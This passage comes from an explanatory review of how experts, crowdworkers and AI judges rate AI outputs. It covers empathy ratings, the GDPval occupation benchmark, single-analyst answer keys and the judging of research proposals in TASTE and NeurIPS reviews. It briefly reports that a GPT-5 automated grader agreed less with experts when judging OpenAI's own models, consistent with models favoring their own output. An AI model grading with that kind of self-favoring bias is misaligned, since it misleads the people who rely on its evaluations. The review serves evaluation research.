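Crowd ratings are often noisier, and only one crowdworker rated each conversation in one set of 50. Random noise could lower kappa, but it wouldn't normally raise average scores on so many scales. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters credit supporters for good intentions, while the experts judge the words.

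The three experts co-wrote the paper. Two were senior communications professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. That shared training doesn't seem to explain the agreement, because the median kappa was between 0.54 and 0.60 for every pair of experts. However, all three share a field, and psychotherapists might apply different standards.

The experts agreed well on behavior that is visible in the text, such as giving practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77) or asking questions that invite the person to say more (0.69). They agreed less on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). Rating visible behavior may be one reason they agreed more than the psychiatrists, who had to judge how much harm a reply might do. The conversations the experts rated also varied more, which tends to raise agreement. For three of the four datasets,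 Kumar and colleagues deliberately included some conversations that crowdworkers had rated very high or very low.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median kappa of 0.60 with the three experts. Northwestern University's announcement, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes AI models as judging empathy almost as well as human experts, where judging well means agreeing with these three.

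On nine scales, Kumar and colleagues could compare the experts' and crowdworkers' ratings with those of the people who had asked for support. The crowdworkers were closer to the support-seekers on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11 for the experts. This may only mean that crowdworkers and support-seekers both rated generously. But if researchers want to know whether someone felt understood, that person's own rating is the most direct evidence, and the experts predicted it poorly.

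### Ways of handling the disagreement

Before choosing a method, researchers need to know whether raters disagree about which standard is right. They could write down each rater's standard and have everyone score a sample of replies under each one. If raters A and C agree when both apply C's standard, they understand it the same way but disagree about whether it is the right one. If they still disagree, the standard is unclear or someone is making mistakes.

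Averaging works best when the disagreement is mostly noise and the goal is to compare systems over many replies. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) used three raters with psychiatric training as a single reference for LLM judges and averaged each model's scores over 1,000 conversations. One judge, o4-mini, ranked nine models on the quality of their guidance almost exactly as the humans had (an ICC of 0.95), but its scores for single replies typically differed from the humans' by about a point. Averages can help a developer choose a model, but they don't show whether a particular reply is acceptable.

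Adjudication can correct oversights, as it did with the retinal photographs. It could help, for instance, when a psychiatrist has missed a hint of suicidal intent. When raters disagree on principle, the result may only reflect who is more stubborn, so researchers should record whether a rater changed their mind because of a fact or gave way on a value.

Another option is to report each outlook separately. Instead of an average of 3.2 for boundaries, a paper could report that at most 8% of replies scored above 2 under C's standard, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before rating and labeling their ratings with it. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or for the chatbot to act more cautiously. Separate reporting is more expensive because each outlook needs several raters to distinguish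 it from one person's habits, and the developer must still decide how to weigh the outlooks.

Developers can make that decision in advance by choosing a panel whose outlook fits the product. Jafari and colleagues give the example of a crisis hotline, where the purpose is known. A general chatbot is harder, because one user may be casually looking for advice while the next is in danger. A company that wants good scores for boundaries would also be tempted to hire A and not C, so it should choose the outlook and publish its reasons before anyone rates a reply. It could also consult patients and caregivers, who may have different views from psychiatrists about what a chatbot should do.

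## Paid professional work: choosing occupations, graders and reference answers

Researchers who want to know how well AI does paid work in general have to choose from hundreds of occupations, whereas the developers of a crisis hotline chatbot already know which domain to test. Researchers who choose by hand may favor jobs that suit their models or that they understand. A fixed rule makes such favoritism harder, although any rule excludes some work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a rule was used to build OpenAI's benchmark of the same name.

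### From the US economy to 44 occupations

The rule has three steps:

1. Take every sector that contributes more than 5% of US GDP. Nine qualified, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%).
2. In each sector, keep the occupations whose work is at least 60% digital.
3. Of those, choose the five with the highest total wages, meaning the number of workers times their average pay.

Only four of the occupations are in retail trade, so the total is 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation.

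GDPval assigns each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its members. It places compliance officers, who check whether organizations obey laws and regulations, under government, though they also work in banks and hospitals. Their total wages of $33.8 billion, the highest on the government list, include pay in other sectors. But GDPval's experts needed experience in the assigned sector, so the tasks presumably cover government compliance and leave out banking. This mismatch between wages and tasks is bigger for general and operations managers, whom GDPval assigns to retail. They earn $477 billion across the economy, more than any other GDPval occupation.

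The sector step also removes occupations based mainly in smaller sectors. Education and construction are not among the nine, so schoolteachers and construction managers could not be selected. Because each sector has its own ranking by total wages, the total needed for selection varies widely. Concierges were selected with $1.8 billion, the fifth-highest total in real estate, while the fifth-ranked occupation in professional services has $108.8 billion.

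For the digital test, GPT-4o sorted the tasks that O\*NET, a US government database, lists for each occupation into digital and non-digital ones. Each task is weighted by its average rating for frequency, importance and relevance. Suppose an occupation has four tasks: reviewing applications (0.8), writing reports (0.7), inspecting premises (0.6) and testifying in court (0.4). Reviewing and writing are digital, and they make up (0.8 + 0.7) / 2.5 = 60% of the total weight. The occupation passes, but the benchmark then leaves out the inspections and testimony, even though the results are reported under the name of the whole occupation.

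GDPval also excludes digital work that requires conversation with other people, personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examines one of the public compliance tasks, which is to design a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. The task doesn't test inspection and record-keeping, which are a large part of the job and begin only when somebody uses the tool on real applicants. GDPval's coverage of police work is similarly narrow. One task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, is to write a report to a police chief about buying new rifles.

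Results for a single occupation therefore need careful reading. In *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), Zhipu AI's model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 80% of compliance tasks, which was four deliverables out of five.

### Hiring and grading

GDPval's experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also needed a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks. These checks are stricter than those in most studies of AI output and probably selected people more senior than the typical worker, so a model that falls short of these experts might still match an average member of the occupation.

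Each expert wrote a request based on real work and supplied a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts from the same occupation then saw the request and any reference files, and ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks and had three people grade every attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a working year of expert time.

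The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name, so some graders may have guessed which deliverables came from AI.

The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time by a measure that gives partial credit for ties. A grade is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two grades is

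agreement = 1 − |grade 1 − grade 2|

so a win and a tie count as 50% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance, because they consider measures such as Cohen's kappa less suitable for ordered grades. But weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered grades, and the correction makes a difference. If a model wins about half of its comparisons and ties are rare, two graders who guess will agree 50% of the time. An agreement of 71% is then (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42 of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

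OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is five points below the experts' agreement with one another, but by the same calculation it is 0.32 of the way from chance to perfect agreement, about three-quarters of the experts' figure. The automated grader agreed with experts less when it judged OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own output.

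Part of the disagreement probably comes from asking graders for one overall preference. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly, so the winner could depend on which of these a grader valued more. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of ratings.

### Old scores and current ones

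Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original GDPval paper, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. A later version of the paper reported roughly 74% for the top model. Both figures predate the current models. Zeinali and colleagues' 2026 results for GLM 5.2 average 58% across the 44 occupations, but the judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rather than experts, so this figure is not directly comparable. Experts checked 32 of Gemini's decisions and agreed with 23, a sample so small that the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

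The most current ranking is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses GDPval's tasks but compares models with each other instead of with professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so these three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win with probability

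1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Opus 5.5 should therefore beat the reference model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash whose rating is fixed at 1600, about 82% of the time. This estimate doesn't show how often Claude would beat an accountant.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of this benchmark, which implies that Astra would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so the ratings may partly reflect how long a model keeps working.

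### Other ways to choose the work

Some benchmarks cover a few professions in more depth. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) has 100 cases each from investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. Its 100 law cases give a much steadier estimate for lawyers than GDPval's five public tasks do, but it doesn't cover clerks. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.0%. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, consulting and law again, but with longer tasks that require agents to work across files and applications. The best agent passed 24.0% of the tasks in January 2026. Both benchmarks come from Mercor, a marketplace for experts, and its choice of professions may partly reflect whom it can recruit.

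Another approach is to collect real freelance projects, which ensures that somebody wanted the work enough to pay for it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Remote Labor Index*. But clients mostly outsource jobs they can hand to a stranger with a written brief, so salaried work that depends on knowing an organization is probably underrepresented. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

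GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measured how often AI work was at least as good as a professional's. In their first results, published a month apart in 2025, the best AI tested matched professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons but on only one in forty of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Disagreement between graders could hardly produce a gap that large, so most of it must come from the choice of tasks and the standard for accepting the work.

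Researchers can also add occupations to an existing benchmark, as Zeinali and colleagues did with GDPWorks, which has 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. About two tasks per occupation can reveal kinds of work that AI handles badly, but are too few to estimate a success rate for any one occupation.

### The same occupation in a different format

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) covers 116 occupations with 480 multiple-choice questions, which a program generated from documents by regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. One question, for veterinarians, is about the maximum concentration of anesthetic gas in the air. Official documents exist for manual jobs too, so this method doesn't have to be limited to digital occupations. However, it tests the knowledge workers should have rather than the work they can produce.

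Nine of the occupations also appear in GDPval. The table groups them by how often AI beat the professional in GDPval and gives the average accuracy of 15 models on ORQA.

| GDPval win rate | ORQA accuracy by occupation | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Personal financial advisors 64%, lawyers 42%, real estate sales agents 33% | 46% |
| 25–49% | Industrial engineers 94%, mechanical engineers 68%, software developers 66%, financial managers 57%, real estate brokers 28% | 63% |
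| Under 25% | Nurse practitioners 83% | 83% |

Krishnan and colleagues see "directional agreement" here, but the averages show the opposite. They suggest that lawyers rank low on ORQA because its questions require a specific legal provision, while GDPval requires a long document. Nurse practitioners may rank high because public health agencies publish so much of the information the job requires.

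The evidence is limited because each occupation has only three to nine ORQA questions. The GDPval placings may not be stable either. GLM 5.2 later matched or beat the professional on four of the five nurse practitioner tasks, so nurse practitioners' low placing may have reflected older models or particular graders. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found a closer match, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between its own AI-generated occupation tests and GDPval scores for the same occupations.

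ORQA and GDPval-AA agree much more closely on the ranking of models than on the ranking of occupations. Their rankings of the 11 models they share have a correlation of 0.92. An employer could use either benchmark to help choose a model, but could not safely rely on them to decide which jobs to give it.

The wording of the request also matters. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark made up of short requests in healthcare and finance. Its healthcare requests average 49 words and 20 files, many of them irrelevant, while GDPval's public prompts average 337 words and about one input file. In one DAYJOB finance task, a user asks whether anything should stop a fund's first reports from going out. The agent has to discover that somebody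 entered a price in South African cents as if it were in rand, which turned a $260,000 position into one of $26 million.

Claude Opus 5.5 also came first on DAYJOB, but passed only 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring an attempt to meet every criterion, since a typical finance task has about 57. A worker with an independent 97% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only 18% of such tasks (0.97^57). When Finley and colleagues required attempts to meet only 90% of the criteria, Claude passed 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance.

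### Weighting the occupations

A benchmark that covers many occupations also needs a way to combine their scores. Suppose two models have these success rates:

| | Total wages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | $80 billion | 40% | 60% |
| Clerks | $15 billion | 80% | 55% |
| Concierges | $5 billion | 90% | 50% |
| Average, equal weights | | 70% | 55% |
| Average, weighted by wages | | 48.5% | 58.8% |

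Model A scores higher if every occupation counts equally, and Model B scores higher if each counts in proportion to its wages (Model A's wage-weighted score is 0.80 × 40 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 90 = 48.5). Equal weights are suited to measuring how widely AI is useful across occupations, and wage weights to measuring how much of the country's pay goes to work that AI can do.

GDPval's public set has five tasks for every occupation, so a simple average gives concierges the same influence as registered nurses, whose total wages are about 180 times as large. Zeinali and colleagues instead weighted each sector by its share of GDP and divided that weight among its occupations by employment. They left wages out of the weights because they had already used them to put a dollar value on each task, and using them again would have given high-paid occupations extra influence. But weighting by GDP gives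 real estate 18% of the weight although its five occupations earn only 2% of the wages, presumably because much of the sector's output is rent.

In practice, the choice of weights may matter less than the invented example suggests. GLM 5.2's success rate is 58% whether the weights are equal, the GDP-based ones or GDPval's wage totals. Weighting by wages also left ORQA's top three models in the same order.

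Unequal weights make the average depend on fewer tasks. General and operations managers account for 16% of the wages in GDPval, so a different verdict on one of their five public tasks would move the overall score by 3.2 percentage points under wage weights, compared with less than half a point under equal weights. Researchers who plan to weight by wages should therefore collect more tasks for the occupations with the highest total wages.

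### When one expert's answer is the key

In GDPval, graders compare the expert's deliverable with other responses and may prefer one of those instead. Many benchmarks use the expert's work as the answer key. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how professionals perform when they are graded against such a key.

Lu and colleagues had 1,001 spreadsheets in which practicing analysts had estimated the value of a company for commercial clients. For 65 companies, there were two or three valuation models built independently. The researchers took one analyst's model as the key and graded another's against it on up to nine quantities, including forecast revenue and the final share price. A quantity passed if it was close enough to the key, for example within 5% for revenue and 10% for the share price. The score was the fraction of quantities that passed.

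Across 108 such comparisons, the median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of the scores were below 0.70. Agreement varied greatly by quantity:

| Quantity | Standard tolerance | Triple tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium (the extra return investors expect from shares) | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta (how strongly a share moves with the market) | 27% | 67% |
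| Long-run growth rate | 27% | 47% |
| Share price | 24% | 53% |
| Cost of capital | 13% | 56% |

Analysts can look up the risk-free rate, while the cost of capital combines several of their own judgments. Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement falls as judgment becomes more important. However, the ranking by agreement also depends on the tolerances. The standard tolerance for the cost of capital is strict, at half a percentage point. At triple the standard tolerance, the long-run growth rate has the lowest agreement, rather than the cost of capital.

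The different figures available to analysts working at different times do not explain the result. Among models built from the same year's accounts, the median score was still 0.33, and none of the 14 comparisons of share price came within 10%.

These differences have large effects. Analysts often value a company's distant future with the formula

value = next year's cash flow / (cost of capital − growth rate)

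A company with a cash flow of $100 million, growth of 2% and a cost of capital of 8% is valued at 100 / (0.08 − 0.02), or $1,667 million. Two analysts of the same company typically differed by 1.47 percentage points on the cost of capital. Raising it by that much, to 9.47%, lowers the value by 20%, to $1,339 million.

The same problem can arise wherever competent people reach different answers, as in legal strategy or engineering design. An AI agent that scores 0.33 against one analyst's key may be as good as another analyst. A higher score isn't clearly better, because an agent could get it by copying the first analyst's habits. At a minimum, a benchmark with a single key should report how other professionals score on it. Rubrics need the same check, since a rubric can turn one person's judgment into a requirement. In DAYJOB's fund task, an agent that finds the $26 million error still fails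 if it recommends releasing the reports once somebody confirms the currency, because the rubric requires a correction first.

Widening the tolerances is a poor solution. At four times the standard width, a third of the comparisons between professionals were still below 0.70, even though a share price 40% away from the answer key counted as correct.

Lu and colleagues propose separating facts from judgments. In their GAUGE benchmark, a program checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and a serious failure caps the total score. One spreadsheet passed 96% of the checks but got only 40 out of 100 because its balance sheet never balanced. For judgments such as the cost of capital, GAUGE accepts any value within a range seen in professional practice.

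The range can be very wide. It allows a difference of 3.74 percentage points from the reference analyst's figure, a gap that a tenth of comparisons exceeded. If the difference can go in either direction, a figure of 8% becomes a range from 4.26% to 11.74%, and the value in the example above could be anything from about $1.0 billion to $4.4 billion. GAUGE narrows the range by also requiring the figure to be usual for the industry.

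When 55 people did GAUGE's tasks, senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, so the scores reflect experience. The best of 24 AI agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, below every senior analyst. (Anthropic has since released stronger models.) But when the range of accepted answers is taken from professional practice, a conventional answer can score well even if it is wrong. Comparing revenue forecasts with the revenue companies later reported would show whether the senior analysts are also more accurate.

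In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid depending on one expert in another way. They collected at least 20 real documents for each of 57 financial occupations and had a language model extract the standards that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents. This removes individual authors' quirks, but it could also remove excellent practices that few people follow. On the resulting rubrics, real professional documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, and documents from three AI systems averaged about 70.

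Even when an expert's work is used only for comparison with a model's output, it matters whether the expert used AI. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2's output with deliverables by experts who had worked alone and by experts who had used AI. The model matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. Someone deciding whether AI can replace an unassisted worker needs the comparison with unassisted experts, but where professionals already use AI, the comparison with AI-assisted work is fairer.

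OpenAI could also have a second professional do all 220 public GDPval tasks for roughly $79,000, and then measure how often one expert's work beats another's. This estimate uses median wages, at which each task costs about $361 of expert time. On the same basis, grading one more model with nine comparisons per task costs up to $170,000, or about twice as much.

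## Research ideas and results: experts judging what is not yet known

Researchers who judge proposals may wait years to learn whether they were right, whereas an analyst who forecasts next year's revenue finds out soon. Often the researchers never find out, because nobody carries out the proposals they reject. Without that feedback, experience does little to improve their judgment, as Kahneman and Klein would predict.

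Few people are qualified to judge new research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems from current theoretical physics. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, and a specialist in one area might not know the terms used in another.

### Ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Forty-nine of them each wrote an idea, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, each proposal included a motivation, a step-by-step plan and a backup plan. An LLM rewrote all the proposals in one style, so that writing habits would not reveal the author.

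Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 10) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61). Only the difference in novelty was statistically significant. The reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with novelty and excitement, but almost not at all with feasibility.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each received a human or AI idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. After this work, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

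Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell, although running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Perhaps the reviewers had given the proposals credit for surprising results that the experiments didn't produce. Only one person carried out each idea, so a badly run experiment could have lowered a good idea's scores, but random assignment should have spread such cases over both groups. The experts' first ratings therefore reflected how promising the ideas sounded but were poor predictors of which source of ideas would produce better papers. Finding this out took more than 4,300 hours of work, which is why most studies stop at the proposal.

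### How TASTE got its labels

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues studied only proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. To get questions for the model, they took 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship, had the model work out what questions might have motivated them, and kept 45 questions. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question.

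The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, recruited through a fellowship program (MATS) and a research center (Constellation). Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

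A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. Four proposals appeared in a large share of the 166 qualifying pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Each answer rests on one person's judgment. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another supplied 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. Those who often felt strongly confident and used the ends of the scale had the most influence, but neither habit shows that they judge well.

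### Where the 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues estimate, without having had anyone take the test, that experienced researchers would get 77% on the benchmark. They based the estimate on the scores of the two researchers who had rated the same proposal but had not discussed it with the person who set the answer.

Suppose that person preferred proposal A to proposal B. The other two researchers gave A scores of 4 and 2, and the two who rated B gave it 3 and 2. There are four ways to combine a score for A with a score for B:

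| Score for A | Score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Agrees |
| 4 | 2 | Agrees |
| 2 | 3 | Disagrees |
| 2 | 2 | Tie, left out |

Agreement for this pair is two out of three. Across the 85 pairs that produced at least one result that wasn't a tie, agreement was 77%. Baig and colleagues think this figure is slightly too low, because some people score more harshly than others, which adds noise when their scores are combined. But the figure also depends on which surplus pairs they removed. Other random choices gave between 70% and 82%, and agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals.

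The selection of pairs matters much more. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs from the same question across all confidence levels, barely better than a coin toss. Baig and colleagues credit discussion and the confidence filter together with raising this to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterward across all confidence levels. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but these figures come from 70 and 58 comparisons, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

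An AI model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found it confusing. More time would presumably resolve most of those. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. An experiment could settle those, but not the 21% in which the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

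Low agreement can also make two kinds of proposal look equally good. In a separate comparison, researchers preferred the AI's proposals to human ones about half the time. But they also agreed with each other only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the AI had caught up. Noisy ratings similarly made it easier to claim human parity in machine translation.

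### What a low score can mean

The 19 models in the original test scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and the other 18 models were within two standard deviations of chance.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, because the standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. The 19 original scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so they look much like the scores of 19 guessers. The luckiest of 19 guessers would be expected to score about 60%. The ranking of the models therefore means very little. Fable 5 may be an exception, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved similarly when it scored one proposal at a time.

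Disagreement among the experts does not explain scores this low. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher independently identifies it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% gives p = 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the answers 87% of the time, and a judge as good as the researchers would match them 77%. A model that scored 60% would pick the better proposal in about 64% of pairs. Errors in the answers pull scores toward 50%, but a good judge would still score well above that.

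The contested pairs also suggest that doubtful answers are not the main problem. If they were, the models should have done much better on pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the answer than on pairs where most contradicted it. On the 63 supported pairs, Fable 5 scored 64% and Kimi K3, the runner-up, scored 57%. Both scored 56% on the 16 contradicted pairs.

Part of the problem was that models often based their choice on how well a proposal answered the question behind it, although the instructions, which were the same ones researchers received, said to ignore this. When both proposals came from the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. There were only 18 such pairs, but a bias like this can push a score below 50%, the average for random guessing. A score well under 40% would be a sign that a model's choices depended on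 a real difference between the proposals but favored the wrong one.

The calculation above assumes that the researchers' errors are independent, so it fails if they share a taste that is wrong. Their choices hint at a shared taste. Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals on separate qualities, and the researchers tended to choose proposals that the models considered more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and harder to complete (correlations with practicality of −0.29 to −0.42). The instructions partly explain the second result, since they told researchers not to worry much about whether a project would fit the time available. But the reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study also rewarded novelty and largely ignored feasibility, and the ideas they favored did not hold up. A model that is better at predicting which projects will work might disagree with such a panel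 and score low as a result. Only carrying out some of the proposals would show whether that is happening.

### Authors who judge attempts at their own question

A finished paper gives reviewers more to go on than a proposal does, but they still disagree. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and a repeat of the process would have turned down roughly half of those accepted the first time. These figures fit together if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers:

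| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| First committee rejects | 12.5% | 62.5% |

The committees agree on 75% of papers, but they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.33. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

Kirgis and colleagues had AI research reviewed by the people who knew its questions best. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave an AI agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each, and asked the original authors to review the resulting papers. The authors had spent months on the same problems, and the agent could not look up their findings. They scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and were confident or certain in their judgment.

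The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question, but this is unlikely to have decided the outcome. The agents' initial plans closely resembled the authors' own, so the authors were not simply rejecting an unfamiliar approach. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds without a single acceptance. Those reviewers raised many of the same problems as the authors, such as conclusions drawn from small or artificial datasets.

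Bias would matter more for a paper of middling quality. In that case, researchers could also give the question to a human team and have the authors review both papers without knowing which one the AI wrote. Time is a bigger obstacle, since each review took days and the study covered only two papers.

### When a model corrects the answer key

Chandra and colleagues also relied on people who had worked on the problems. They invited physicists they knew to supply hard problems with answers that nobody could guess or look up. Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, for example by changing the number of dimensions. The researchers then turned the answers into numbers so no judge had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

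GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the contributors rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers all matched the corrected solutions.

The number of errors is not given, but if there were four, Astra would have scored 45 out of 50, or 90%, and a perfect solver could have scored at most 92%. A few mistakes in the answer key hardly matter while models fail most of the problems, but they may account for most of the points lost by models that are nearly perfect. Chandra and colleagues note that models do worse on some other physics benchmarks whose problems look easier, and cite work suggesting that some of those benchmarks contain inaccurate evaluations.

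Rechecking only a model's apparent mistakes can raise its score but never lower it. Researchers should also recheck some answers that match the key, because the expert and the model may have copied the same faulty formula from the literature. Experts may also give in too easily to a model with a strong reputation, so an independent physicist could compare the expert's solution with the model's without knowing which is which.

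Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so even this answer key was not purely human. A physicist can still find an error in the key by redoing a calculation, but there is no calculation to redo when a model disagrees with the researcher who set an answer in TASTE.

### Agreement in other fields

Weak agreement also occurs among experts outside AI research. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Every expert had at least five years' experience in the field. Technical experts also needed peer-reviewed publications, and business experts needed a background in consulting or in developing new business.

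In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two people judged whether later papers had answered questions about astronomy. The table compares these results with the earlier ones. For comparisons with two options, the corrected figure is how far the result lies from 50% to 100%, as a share of that range. The measures differ, so only large gaps between results mean much.

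| What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety proposals, before discussion | 53% | 0.06 |
| AI safety proposals, the pairs in TASTE | 77% | 0.54 |
| NeurIPS papers, accept or reject | about 75% | about 0.33 |
| Business ideas in language technology: innovativeness | | 0.33 |
| Business ideas in language technology: technical validity | | −0.03 |
| Business ideas in materials chemistry: innovativeness | | 0.46 |
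| Business ideas in materials chemistry: technical validity | | −0.28 |
| Whether later papers answered an astronomy question | | 0.17 |

The experts agreed more on whether an idea was innovative than on whether it was technically sound, which is surprising because soundness seems closer to a question of fact. Chemistry had only four experts, and these agreement figures can be negative when some experts rate more harshly than others. The experts also skipped the later questions for any idea they found too vague, which removed some of the worst ideas and made the rest harder to tell apart.

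Hirota and colleagues argue that experts agree better on which ideas are strong than on exact scores, but the measure they use as evidence is not corrected for chance. It takes the number of ideas that two experts both placed above their own median and divides it by the number that at least one of them placed there. If two people each pick half of the ideas at random, on average they will have a quarter of the ideas in common and pick three-quarters between them, which gives a value of about 0.33. One of the published values is 0.33, so it may reflect no agreement beyond chance.

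Asking experts to explain their standards may not help much either. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to get a language model to reproduce the scores that nine experts gave to similar business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may not know how they decide, and they wrote down their criteria only after scoring. However, the model was small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same criteria.

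### Letting later events decide

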